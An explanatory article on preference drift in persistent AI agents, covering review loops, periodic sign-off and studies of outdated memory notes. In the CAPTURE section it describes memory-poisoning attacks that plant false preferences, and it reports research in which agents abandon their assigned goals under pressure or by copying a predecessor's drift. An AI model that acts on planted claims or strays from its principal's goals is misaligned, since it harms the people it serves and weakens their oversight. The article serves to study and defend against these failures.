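# Keeping an AI system in line with its principal's wishes over time: preference drift, review of past decisions and periodic sign-off

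## What is a review loop, and what does drift mean?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as e-mail, a calendar and a payment account. Hardly any principal can write down in advance everything they want, so the agent needs some way to predict what the principal would choose. Whatever supplies those predictions is the preference model. It may work well when the agent starts and badly half a year later, because the principal's wishes, the circumstances or the agent itself have changed. Drift is this growing gap between what the model predicts and what the principal would choose. One remedy is a review loop, in which a human checks some of the agent's recent decisions at regular intervals and corrects the wrong ones. The corrections go into the preference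 model, and the principal decides whether the agent may carry on for a further period.

Suppose an AI assistant handles mail, bookings and small purchases for the owner of a small firm. It makes 2,000 decisions a month, most of them too minor for anyone to remember, such as answering a supplier, moving an appointment, reordering printer paper or leaving an invitation unanswered. The owner has time to look at 50 of the 2,000, or 2.5 per cent.

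Assistants similar to this one came onto the market in the autumn of 2026. The AI developer OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously in the background on their own cloud computer, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Three weeks later, its competitor Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as an app for professionals and small business owners that keeps working after the user has stepped away. Such agents seem always on to the user but are idle most of the time, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026). An event, such as a scheduled task, wakes the agent to do some work. The agent then saves information for later and goes idle until the next event, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

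The blog post *Long-running Agents* distinguishes long execution, where a job takes hours or days, from persistent agency, where an agent outlives any single task, accumulates memory and learns its user's preferences. Drift is mainly a problem with persistent agency, because the principal's wishes have far more time to change over a year of service than during an eight-hour job. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex chains of actions. It lists reviewing decisions in batches among the alternatives.

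### Where the preference model sits

A preference model can sit in four places, and most agents use more than one of them.

An agent can keep short notes about its principal in memory, such as "prefers morning meetings". It retrieves the relevant notes when a task comes up, and adds or rewrites notes when it receives new information. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built a shopping agent and a household robot agent with this kind of memory, using a separate store for each user.

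Written rules, unlike notes, apply every time, whether or not a memory search finds them. They may be in the prompt, the standing text that the language model receives before each task, or in the settings of the surrounding software. Digital Trends reported that a user of Dots can write custom rules that sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. The vendor sets some rules. Claude Duet, for example, may not trade stocks even when its user approves, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*.

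A learned reward model is a separate program that scores a possible output by estimating how much people would like it. The last place preferences can be stored is the trained weights, the billions of numerical parameters inside the language model itself. Nobody can read off or edit these preferences line by line. In most products the weights stay frozen while the agent works, and Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, complains that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is lost because the corrections never reach the weights. He proposes continuing to train the model on its principal's answers, and he has founded a startup on that idea, so he is an interested party. His complaint applies less to agents that keep notes, since they can record corrections there, though he finds such workarounds clumsy.

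The reward model and much of what the weights contain come from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, or give each a rating. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The usual assumption, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is that people choose in a noisily rational way: the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value to the chooser. For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), this gives

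P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

where β stands for how consistently people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they err less and less. With β = 1, a lead of 2 points for A means that 88 per cent of choices should go to A. The fitting procedure adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In a further round of training the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

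That formula has no term for time. A model fitted once to people's comparisons captures only what those people preferred in the weeks when they made them. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the method has hidden assumptions, including that preferences are static and independent of context. A second defect for the owner of the small firm is that most of those people are strangers to her. Some methods fit a model to one user, but Liang and colleagues object that these typically rely on a lot of that user's data and a single round of training, which makes it hard to follow changing preferences.

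### Drift in symbols

Write W(t) for what the principal wants at time t and M(t) for the system's model of it. When a decision comes up, the system takes the action that looks best under M(t). The loss is

L(t) = 1 if the action chosen under M(t) is not one that W(t) calls for, and L(t) = 0 otherwise.

Where several actions would suit the principal equally well, each has a loss of 0. Liang and colleagues use the same construction in their own notation and give the agent the goal of minimizing the total loss.

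The average of L over a period is the error rate, q. If q is 2 per cent, the small-firm assistant makes 40 wrong decisions in a month. Drift means that this number rises over time, say from 40 in January to 120 in June. An assistant that makes 40 every month is inaccurate but not drifting. Drift can come from a change in either W(t) or M(t). The owner may have fallen out with a supplier the assistant still orders from, in which case W(t) changed and M(t) did not. Or the vendor may have replaced the language model, and letters that used to be brisk are now chatty, although the owner's taste has not changed.

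M(t) can also be wrong for a long time without any loss. A stale note about which clients receive a year-end present does no harm until December, when a whole batch of decisions depends on it. A low error rate in the summer is therefore weak evidence about the preference model as a whole, because it covers only the parts that the summer's decisions used.

The notation gives the same loss of 1 to a clumsy greeting and to a payment into the wrong account, so anyone who cares about the size of the damage has to add weights. It also depends on there being a definite W(t), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that once a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what being aligned with them means. They would rather judge a general assistant by what a good assistant does. A review loop partly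 avoids the problem by counting a decision as wrong if the principal would reject it on careful inspection. This gives reviewers a usable test but leaves the philosophical question open.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose that until February the owner wanted the cheapest train ticket for every journey. Since then her clients have started moving meetings at short notice, and she would now rather pay more for an exchangeable ticket for those trips. She has not told the assistant, and its memory still contains the note "book the cheapest fare".

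Throughout March the assistant records its decisions. A useful entry includes the event that prompted the decision, the information available, the notes and rules in force, and the action taken. Without the notes, a reviewer could see that the ticket was not exchangeable but not what led to the choice. Branwen recommends an append-only log, where the software can add entries but not alter old ones, partly because developers can then retrain or replace the model from the log at any time. Commercial systems already keep similar records. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents, stores events in a session log outside the model's working context. Anthropic points out that material the software removes from that context can be recovered only if it has been stored.

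At the end of the month the software draws a sample of 50 from the 2,000 entries. In the simplest scheme the draw is random, so each decision has a one in 40 chance of being picked. The owner, or someone she trusts with the task, then judges each of the 50 as acceptable or wrong. Reviewers overlook some mistakes, and the catch rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions in the sample that they mark as wrong. If q is 4 per cent, 80 decisions in March were wrong and the sample contains two of them on average. With a catch rate of one half, the reviewer marks one. The review is still useful, even though it misses nearly all individual mistakes, because one bad ticket can lead to the note behind it, and the same note may have produced a dozen others.

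A correction can be just the word "wrong", or it can include the right answer and the reason. Here the owner writes that she wants an exchangeable ticket for any journey to a client. If she had written only "wrong", it would have been unclear whether she objected to the price, the departure time or the railway company. The next step is the update, which here means rewriting one line of text. If the preference had been in the trained weights, the update would have required another round of training.

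Before the updated assistant returns to work, it must pass a test on the reference set, a collection of past decisions that the principal has approved or corrected. The software replays these cases without sending or buying anything and compares the results with the recorded answers. The assistant should now get the new ticket case right and still choose the cheapest printer paper. If the update had given it a general preference for flexible and expensive options, it would choose a more expensive paper. The reference set also needs updating. It may contain the owner's approvals from last autumn of cheap tickets for client visits, and unless someone removes them, the test will penalise the behaviour she has just asked for.

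The cycle ends with the sign-off, when the owner looks at the results and records her approval for the assistant to keep handling mail, bookings and purchases up to, say, £200 until the end of April. The time between reviews is the review interval, T, which is one month here.

The owner can also step in between reviews. Liang and colleagues distinguish two channels for this. The agent can ask a pre-action question, typically because its memory contains nothing relevant, and the user can give post-action feedback, objecting after seeing the result. A review is scheduled post-action feedback, and it covers decisions whose results the owner would otherwise never have noticed.

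### Three human roles

People often describe any such arrangement as having a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers many different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident, and notes that the person has different information in each. Someone who approves a plan in outline cannot catch an error in its details. In the small firm, three jobs are easy to mix up: approving an action beforehand, reviewing a sample afterwards and renewing the assistant's authority.

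Approval beforehand concerns one action that has not happened yet. Anthropic designed Claude Duet to check with its user before payments, deletions, signatures and outgoing messages, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). This is the only one of the three jobs that can stop an irreversible mistake before it happens, but it takes a lot of the user's attention. If the small-firm assistant asked about everything, the owner would face about 67 requests a day and would soon click without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A click on "approve" is therefore poor evidence of W(t), and the review loop should not add decisions to the reference set on that basis alone.

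A reviewer who looks at a sample afterwards cannot call back a letter that has already been sent. But the reviewer has time, can often see how things turned out, and can compare similar cases, which is hard for someone answering isolated requests. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent software, uses "post-execution review" for a different process, in which the agent does the work but a person inspects each result before the agent commits it or continues. In a sampled review, the agent doesn't wait for the reviewer, who never sees 1,950 of the month's 2,000 decisions.

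Renewal of authority covers the agent as a whole. The owner decides whether it may keep acting, with which powers, and until when. A consent screen at the start does not settle these questions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight requires the power to revoke permission partway through a task. If the sign-off also has an end date, the agent's authority lapses unless the owner renews it. The scope of the sign-off matters as much as its end date. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) prove, for idealised and perfectly rational parties, that a principal willing to hand over every kind of decision needs an agent with almost exactly the principal's own values. For a limited class of decisions, delegation can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment, provided the agent is better informed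 or can do things the principal cannot. On that reasoning, the owner might let the agent buy train tickets but keep decisions about contracts to herself.

Authority and preference are also separate standards for judging a single decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. It scored actions twice, once by whether the assigned task required them and again by whether they matched the participant's own preferences, because the two answers can conflict. They conflict for the cheap ticket in March, which the assistant had the authority to buy but the owner did not want.

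## Why does a system's picture of its principal go wrong over time?

The assistant booked the cheap train ticket in March because it relied on a note that no longer matched the owner's wishes, but the same booking could have had four other causes. The assistant might have applied a remark about her holidays to a business trip, or acted on a false preference that someone had planted in its memory. It might have been copying its own earlier bookings. Or the vendor might have replaced the language model, and the new one handled the old notes differently. In a review sample, all five would appear as a booking the owner rejects, but they need different repairs.

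### The principal changes

Wishes change with circumstances, and sometimes because of the assistant's own suggestions. To measure how often preferences change, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described something new they planned to do in the next fortnight, picked six of their preferences that it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. Of 470 plans that went ahead, 17.5 per cent came with a large change, defined as a move of at least three points in between two and five of the six ratings. With a threshold of two points instead of three, the share rises to 46 per cent.

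Both figures probably overstate how fast preferences change in general. Participants picked preferences they expected the event to affect, and some ratings would have changed without any event. The sample was also unusual, since nearly everyone was under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, many such events happen during a year of service, and the principal may mention one without saying what it changes.

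Li and colleagues built their benchmark around that situation. They generated six months of conversation, about 4,300 turns, for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice, but never says so. The model under test chooses among five replies. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

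The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20 per cent that guessing would give, which is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Outdated preferences made up 29.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors had been spread evenly. This effect was small compared with the general difficulty of the task, since the models averaged 25.1 per cent on changed preferences and only 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones.

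Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5 per cent right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 per cent. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points over the shortened history. The models therefore had more trouble inferring the new preference from the event than finding the relevant passage. People seem better at this inference. In 52 of 60 cases, at least two of the three annotators picked the intended new preference, although Li and colleagues had shown them the old preference and the right conversation.

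An assistant that keeps notes may do worse still. The two newer models scored 21.5 and 42 per cent when they answered from notes they had written on the relevant conversations, even though they had been told to record any changed preference. A standard keyword search of the old conversations found the one about the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, slightly less often than a random draw of the same size. Someone talking about a new job does not use the words that appear in a later question about train tickets. The owner of the small firm would do better to write one plain sentence about exchangeable tickets than to rely on the assistant to work out her preference from her mail.

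### Notes lose their context

The preference model can also get worse even if the principal's preferences stay the same. Memory software condenses conversations into short notes and often drops the situation in which a preference applied. "Took the cheapest room in Lisbon because she was only sleeping there" becomes "prefers the cheapest option". A later clean-up may merge this with a note about printer paper, and a memory search may then retrieve the merged note when the assistant has to send a signed contract by courier.

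Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leak in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They wrote 105 professional tasks covering five personal traits, including impatience and thrift, in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The agent did each task with no memories, with a few neutral ones, and with a few that showed the trait in the user's private life. A tool call is the structured command an agent uses to book, buy or alter something, and its parameters are the settings in that command. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent then picks a quick check instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

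The measure was the share of important parameters for which the model chose a worse value with memories than without them. This share was between 5 and 12 per cent with neutral memories, depending on the model, and between 38 and 83 per cent with the trait memories. All eight models showed the effect, and it persisted when three widely used memory frameworks stored and retrieved the memories. These frameworks often removed the personal context and kept the preference as a general instruction, so the model lacked the information it needed to tell that the note was irrelevant.

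These are worst-case numbers. A language model had rewritten each scenario over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible, and some memories shared words with the tool's settings. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios with the same trait. The excess over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Nobody knows how often such leaks happen in ordinary use, but tools outside the laboratory can be susceptible. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10 per cent as having susceptible settings, and Dabas and colleagues induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried.

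Simple defences helped only partly. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 50 to 33 per cent. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. But on 50 harder cases it also removed 39 per cent of the relevant memories, such as a user's liking for Peter Singer's ethics when the task was to plan meals.

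A system's picture of its principal can go wrong even when every note in its memory is true. Each new note is one more that a search can retrieve where it doesn't apply, so the error rate can rise as the memory fills. The system's own guesses can add to the problem. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a loop in which a system's past inferences about a user feed its next ones, until the accumulated history outweighs the user's current message. The paper illustrates this with an invented conversation and offers no measurements. It also warns, plausibly, that users may enjoy the system more as this happens, because it seems to know them.

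### Someone plants a false preference

An assistant that handles mail reads a lot of text by strangers. If the software stores a stranger's claim about the principal as though it came from her, the claim can influence decisions for months. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent whose memory contains a preference for detailed technical explanations. In week six, a sentence appears in its working context saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. She may have moved into management, want brevity only in some meetings, or have been sarcastic after a long answer. Or an attacker may have put the sentence into a document that the agent retrieved.

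A system that trusts only the user's own messages can still take in planted claims, because people paste passages from other people's documents into their messages. Trusting everything is worse. In simulated attacks by Hossain and colleagues, an agent that relied on its whole history without a defence acted on the planted claim 43 per cent of the time, and one that favoured recent statements did so 52 per cent of the time. These figures compare types of memory under attack and do not measure how likely an attack on the owner's firm is.

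### Long work changes the agent's behaviour

An agent can also depart from instructions that nobody has touched. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models run a simulated investment fund. Standing instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News items and messages from employees and investors then pressed the opposite aim, without ever ordering a switch. The drift score compares two shares:

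drift = φ(undisturbed run) − φ(test run), or 0 if the result is negative

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. If it invested 80 per cent that way when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted in some conditions. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, but dropped sharply when the instruction added that this was the only goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced part of the history with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, not just forgetting a distant instruction. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically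 significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, from 2025, and found almost no drift under the same kind of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already strayed from its goal, several continued its drift. Some models that reason at length before acting could identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the fund experiments. Results differed in a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, so these numbers don't establish a general drift rate.

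In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. An agent with a long record of the old behaviour in its working context may therefore go on as before if the owner's correction changes only a written rule.

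Changes in behaviour can also come from the work itself. Hall, Imas and Nguyen, in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" in a team that summarised technical documents. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick acceptance. The others had adequate work rejected five or six times and were told only that it still fell short. The experiment also varied pay, the manager's manner and the threat of replacement. Afterwards the agents filled in a survey of political attitudes.

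Repetitive, rejected work made the models more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and treatment made little difference. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. New agents that read the rejected workers' notes showed some of the same shift, even though their own work went smoothly. One of the three researchers discloses paid advisory work for Meta and others in his own posting of the article.

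A reader's comment under the article objects that this is not preference drift, because the model is recognising and playing a familiar role from its training data, the frustrated worker under a bad manager. Hall, Imas and Nguyen largely accept this description but reply that a role can affect decisions about insurance claims or job applicants just as a conviction would. That is possible, but they measured survey answers, tweets and opinion pieces, and did not test whether the models made decisions that a principal would reject. They also saw signs that the models had detected that they were in an experiment. The finding about notes is more useful to the principal than the finding about political views, because it means a temporary change in attitude in one session can carry over to the next through a file that nobody reads.

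### The supplier replaces the model

When a vendor upgrades the language model, an assistant's decisions may change even though its notes and rules stay the same. The evidence is indirect because it comes from giving the same material to different models rather than from following a working assistant through an upgrade. Dabas and colleagues found that the same trait memories degraded 38 per cent of the important settings in one model and 83 per cent in another.

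Newer models are not always better at this. When Li and colleagues tested models on the same conversation histories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.8 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 32.2 per cent. GPT-4o scored 24.6 per cent and GPT-5 scored 13.5 per cent. Part of the drop may arise because the researchers used other models from the same families to select hard questions.

Wording that is clear enough for one model can also be too loose for another. When Menon and colleagues removed an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including money already invested, from the standing instructions, GPT-5-mini drifted, though it had followed the full version reliably. Most of the other models changed little. A rule such as "keep travel costs sensible" may have worked for a year only because of how one model happened to interpret it.

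### Matching the repair to the cause

Suppose the owner finds that the assistant sent a signed contract by the cheapest courier, relying on a note that she prefers cheap options, and marks the decision as wrong. The right correction depends on how the note came to be wrong. If speed matters more to her than it used to, the note should be updated. If the assistant generalised from a hotel room in Lisbon, the note should be restored to its original scope, because changing it to "prefers fast and reliable options" would lead to a similar mistake on her next holiday. If someone planted the note, the assistant should delete it and look for anything else from the same source. Updating it as if it were merely out of date would leave any other false notes in place.

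If the assistant is copying its own past bookings, the rule may already be correct, and the sensible repair is to restart the assistant without the old record. After a change of model, the notes may also be correct, and the assistant then needs a retest on the reference set, and perhaps clearer rules, before anyone edits a preference. The owner's standards may also have shifted while she was reviewing, in which case the assistant needs no repair.

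To tell these cases apart, she needs the log to show the notes in force, where each one came from, when it entered the memory and which version of the model was running. Timing also helps, because a new model is likely to affect many kinds of decision from one date on, whereas a change of mind about couriers should not affect how the system handles invitations. The hardest cases to tell apart are a real change of mind and a planted one, since both can consist of a single plausible sentence.

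### How CAPTURE tells a change of mind from a planted note

Hossain and colleagues begin with a limit on simple rules. Many systems decide whether to accept a new preference from two cues: how long ago the old one was last confirmed, and through which channel the new one arrived. Let F be the share of planted claims that a rule accepts and G the share of genuine changes that it rejects. For any rule that uses only these cues, against an attacker who imitates genuine changes as well as possible,

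F + G ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how far the cues still differ between genuine and planted claims, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully distinguishable). If δ is 0.2, a rule that lets in only 10 per cent of planted claims must reject at least 70 per cent of genuine ones. A system can escape this limit by using more of the history, or by asking the user.

CAPTURE does both, using two components. The first, a small language model, turns each incoming message or document into a structured claim with its scope, likely duration and source, or skips it if it contains no preference, as about seven in ten do. The second, the gate, keeps an estimate of the user's state that changes as time passes, and picks one of six actions: keep the existing preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular situation, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. It asks when its probabilities are spread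 too evenly across the six actions. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold for asking to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. If every decision of the small-firm assistant counted as an interaction, the owner could still face 167 questions a month.

Accepted claims go into a memory with three layers, for stable preferences, preferences tied to a context and passing goals. Confidence in a preference fades unless new evidence confirms it:

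confidence = c₀ · s · exp(−γ · days since last confirmed)

Here c₀ is the confidence when the entry is written, s is a factor between 0 and 1 that the gate supplies, and γ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the layer. If s stays constant, after 30 days a stable preference keeps 74 per cent of its confidence, a contextual one keeps 5 per cent, and a passing goal keeps almost none. Overwriting a stable preference takes repeated evidence, so a single sentence cannot do it.

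A claim in quarantine stays in the memory but cannot influence replies. The software discards it after 14 days unless something corroborates it. That is too soon for a monthly review, because if the owner hinted at a real change only once, early in the month, the claim would be gone before she looked.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated episodes of 12 to 20 turns each. The comparison systems included one that favours recent statements, one that records which preference has replaced which, one that accepts only input from the user's own channel, and a more conventional model trained on the same labelled examples as CAPTURE.

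| Method | Planted claims that succeed | The same, when the attacker adapts | Genuine changes followed | False updates from jokes, typos and weak hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Track replaced preferences | 34.8% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Accept the user's channel only | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Conventional model, same training | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
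| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE is much more secure against fixed attacks and adapts only slightly less. The channel rule is slightly better against claims in outside documents, but when the user has pasted in the attacker's text, it fails 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for CAPTURE. The conventional model's results show that most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from training on labelled examples of genuine and planted changes. The layered memory and the treatment of time add less.

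Attacks on CAPTURE succeeded more than twice as often when the adaptive attacker could rehearse against a copy of the system. The difference in attack success between CAPTURE and the channel rule was then within the margin of error, and CAPTURE's remaining advantage was that it followed more genuine changes. Twelve outside testers who had not seen the attack templates succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time. The episodes are synthetic, and Hossain and colleagues treat their figures as comparisons between methods, not as estimates for deployed systems.

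CAPTURE was also tested on HorizonBench, without further training and with its questions to the user switched off. It scored 0.72 on resolving contradictions between old and new preferences, compared with 0.58 for the memory that favours recent statements. The two scored almost the same on revising beliefs. HorizonBench contains no attacks, so the results are evidence for CAPTURE's preference tracking but not for its security.

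CAPTURE checks claims as they enter memory. A new language model from the vendor and a habit the agent has copied from its own record do not enter memory as claims, so the owner would still have to replay the reference set to detect either.

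## Why is it not enough for the system to ask when unsure?

Even if an assistant asks its owner whenever it is in doubt, she still needs to review its past decisions, because it can go against her wishes without being in doubt. When the assistant booked the cheap train ticket in March, its memory contained a clear note that fitted the task, so nothing prompted it to ask.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a typical version of the rule. Before each step, the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 (the goal fixes every detail) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. The small-firm assistant, with "book the cheapest fare" in its notes, would probably rate a train booking near 0 whether the note was a week or a year old.

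Liang and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. An agent that has no record of a user's preference can notice the gap and ask, but an agent with an outdated record is "confidently wrong" and has no reason to ask. Their framework, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), addresses the first with questions before the agent acts and the second with feedback afterwards. A language model condenses each answer or objection into a note, and the software merges it into the most similar existing note, or adds it separately if none is similar enough.

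According to the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), software can hardly detect a change in what counts as the right answer unless someone gives it some right answers. The owner's requests for train tickets look the same before and after she changes her mind, so the system cannot tell from them that her wishes have changed.

### Counting the errors

Liang and colleagues prove how much each channel matters by counting errors over T decisions, during which the preference changes at most K times. Suppose the assistant books 100 client journeys in a year, and the owner switches once from wanting cheap tickets to wanting exchangeable ones, so T is 100 and K is 1. The switch is equally likely to come at any journey, and the owner never comments on a booking.

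Without feedback, the assistant's choices cannot depend on when the change happened. By journey number t, it has happened with probability t/T. A cheap ticket is therefore wrong with probability t/T, and an exchangeable one with probability (T − t)/T. Even the better choice fails with the smaller of these probabilities, so over the year

expected errors ≥ (1/T) × the sum of min(t, T − t) over all journeys ≈ T/4

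That is 25 wrong tickets. To get only that many wrong, the assistant would have to know in advance that a change was coming and switch halfway through the year. If it follows its old note, it gets about 50 wrong on average. In both cases, errors grow in proportion to T.

Now suppose the owner objects to the first wrong ticket and explains what she wanted. The assistant corrects the note and books the right tickets until her next change of mind. It makes at most one error per change, so at most K in total, however many journeys there are.

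Pre-action questions reduce the errors that come from missing knowledge. Let γ be the share of decisions for which the assistant lacks the information it needs. If it never asks, it gets some of these wrong, and the errors grow with γT. A well-chosen question with m possible answers cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, and k such questions cut it to m^(−k). With both channels,

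expected errors ≤ K + γT · m^(−k)

If 20 of the 100 journeys are unclear and the assistant asks one question with four possible answers about each, the limit is 1 + 20/4 = 6 errors. A second such question about each would lower the limit to 2.25.

The proof that post-action feedback is necessary has a gap because it assumes that every decision looks clear to the agent. An agent that expected a preference to change at a random time in the year would be close to fifty-fifty by midyear on whether it had changed. Its decisions would then be ambiguous under the proof's definition, and the agent could ask about them. The result therefore applies to agents that don't allow for preferences going out of date, such as one that relies on a plain file of notes. It doesn't apply to an agent whose confidence in its notes fades over time, as in CAPTURE, because an old note can eventually lead to a question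 even if nobody has reported a mistake.

### An experiment with changed users

Liang and colleagues tested the two channels on simulated users in two domains. In the household domain, 40 users each made 30 requests per phase, such as asking a robot for their favourite drink. In the shopping domain, 20 users each made 45 requests per phase, and the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. Language models played the users, but a rule-based program judged the purchases.

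The experiment had four phases. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, first learned each user's preferences, then took a test on new tasks without feedback. For the third phase, Liang and colleagues inverted the household preferences, so that someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and reshuffled the product features that shoppers liked. The agents went through the original requests again, with feedback based on the new preferences, and then took a second test. They could ask at most one question per task.

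| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Pre-action questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Post-action feedback only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household domain, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked because it already had notes on its users, but those notes were now wrong. Agents that received feedback afterwards scored about 33 points higher. Adding questions to feedback made almost no difference by that stage. Questions mainly helped by preventing mistakes in the first phase, when memory was still empty. The problem remained with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The agent that could both ask beforehand and receive feedback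 afterwards rose to 78.8 per cent after the change, while the one that could only ask beforehand stayed at 35.1 per cent.

Comparison with the agent that had no memory makes asking look worse than it was. That agent improved from 32.3 to 44.8 per cent when the users' tastes were inverted, although it had learned nothing. Liang and colleagues had deliberately given the original users unconventional tastes, so the inverted tastes were probably closer to what a language model would guess anyway.

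In shopping, the agent that only asked beforehand clearly beat the one without memory, and did better after the change than before it. This is possibly because a purchase depended on several features and the agent could ask about only one, so its notes still had gaps in the third phase. Asking about those gaps would have revealed the new preferences. Reshuffling preferences also leaves some old notes correct by chance, whereas inverting them makes nearly all the notes wrong. A real principal seldom reverses every preference at once, so the household result is close to a worst case.

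The experiment also shows that the limit of one error per change is optimistic. Each user changed once, but the best household agent failed 31 per cent of the final test after a whole phase of corrections. The proof assumes that one correction gives the agent all the information it needs until the next change. In the experiment, one change altered many preferences, each with its own exceptions, so an objection about tea would not help the agent learn where to store the cups.

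Even a correction about the right subject may not carry over to later decisions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on users' preferences for how an agent deals with them. It found that systems that search stored notes can record a preference and still fail to retrieve it when a decision depends on it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a case in which a memory system of this kind kept returning outdated food preferences because it ranked entries by similarity to the request and had no way to demote old ones.

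### When nobody objects

The simulated users also objected to every wrong action, which no busy owner would do. Suppose she notices and reports each wrong ticket with probability p. The expected number of errors per change of mind is then 1/p instead of 1. If she reports one in ten, each change of mind leads to ten wrong tickets on average. A review that covers one decision in 40 raises p only slightly, and by less if the reviewer overlooks mistakes.

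For some errors, p is close to zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can observe when a user rejects a poor suggestion, but not whether the user needed help when it stayed silent. If the small-firm assistant ignores an invitation that the owner would now accept, she may never find out. Errors like this can grow in proportion to T even if she reports every mistake she sees.

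An assistant can learn stable preferences from sparse feedback. In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on 51 interactions with each of 256 simulated users, who commented on only some of its replies. When a comment was missing, the assistant predicted the user's score and learned from that prediction. On new tasks, it scored 2.36 out of 10 before training. After training, it scored 4.58 when users commented on a quarter of the replies and 4.74 when they commented on three quarters.

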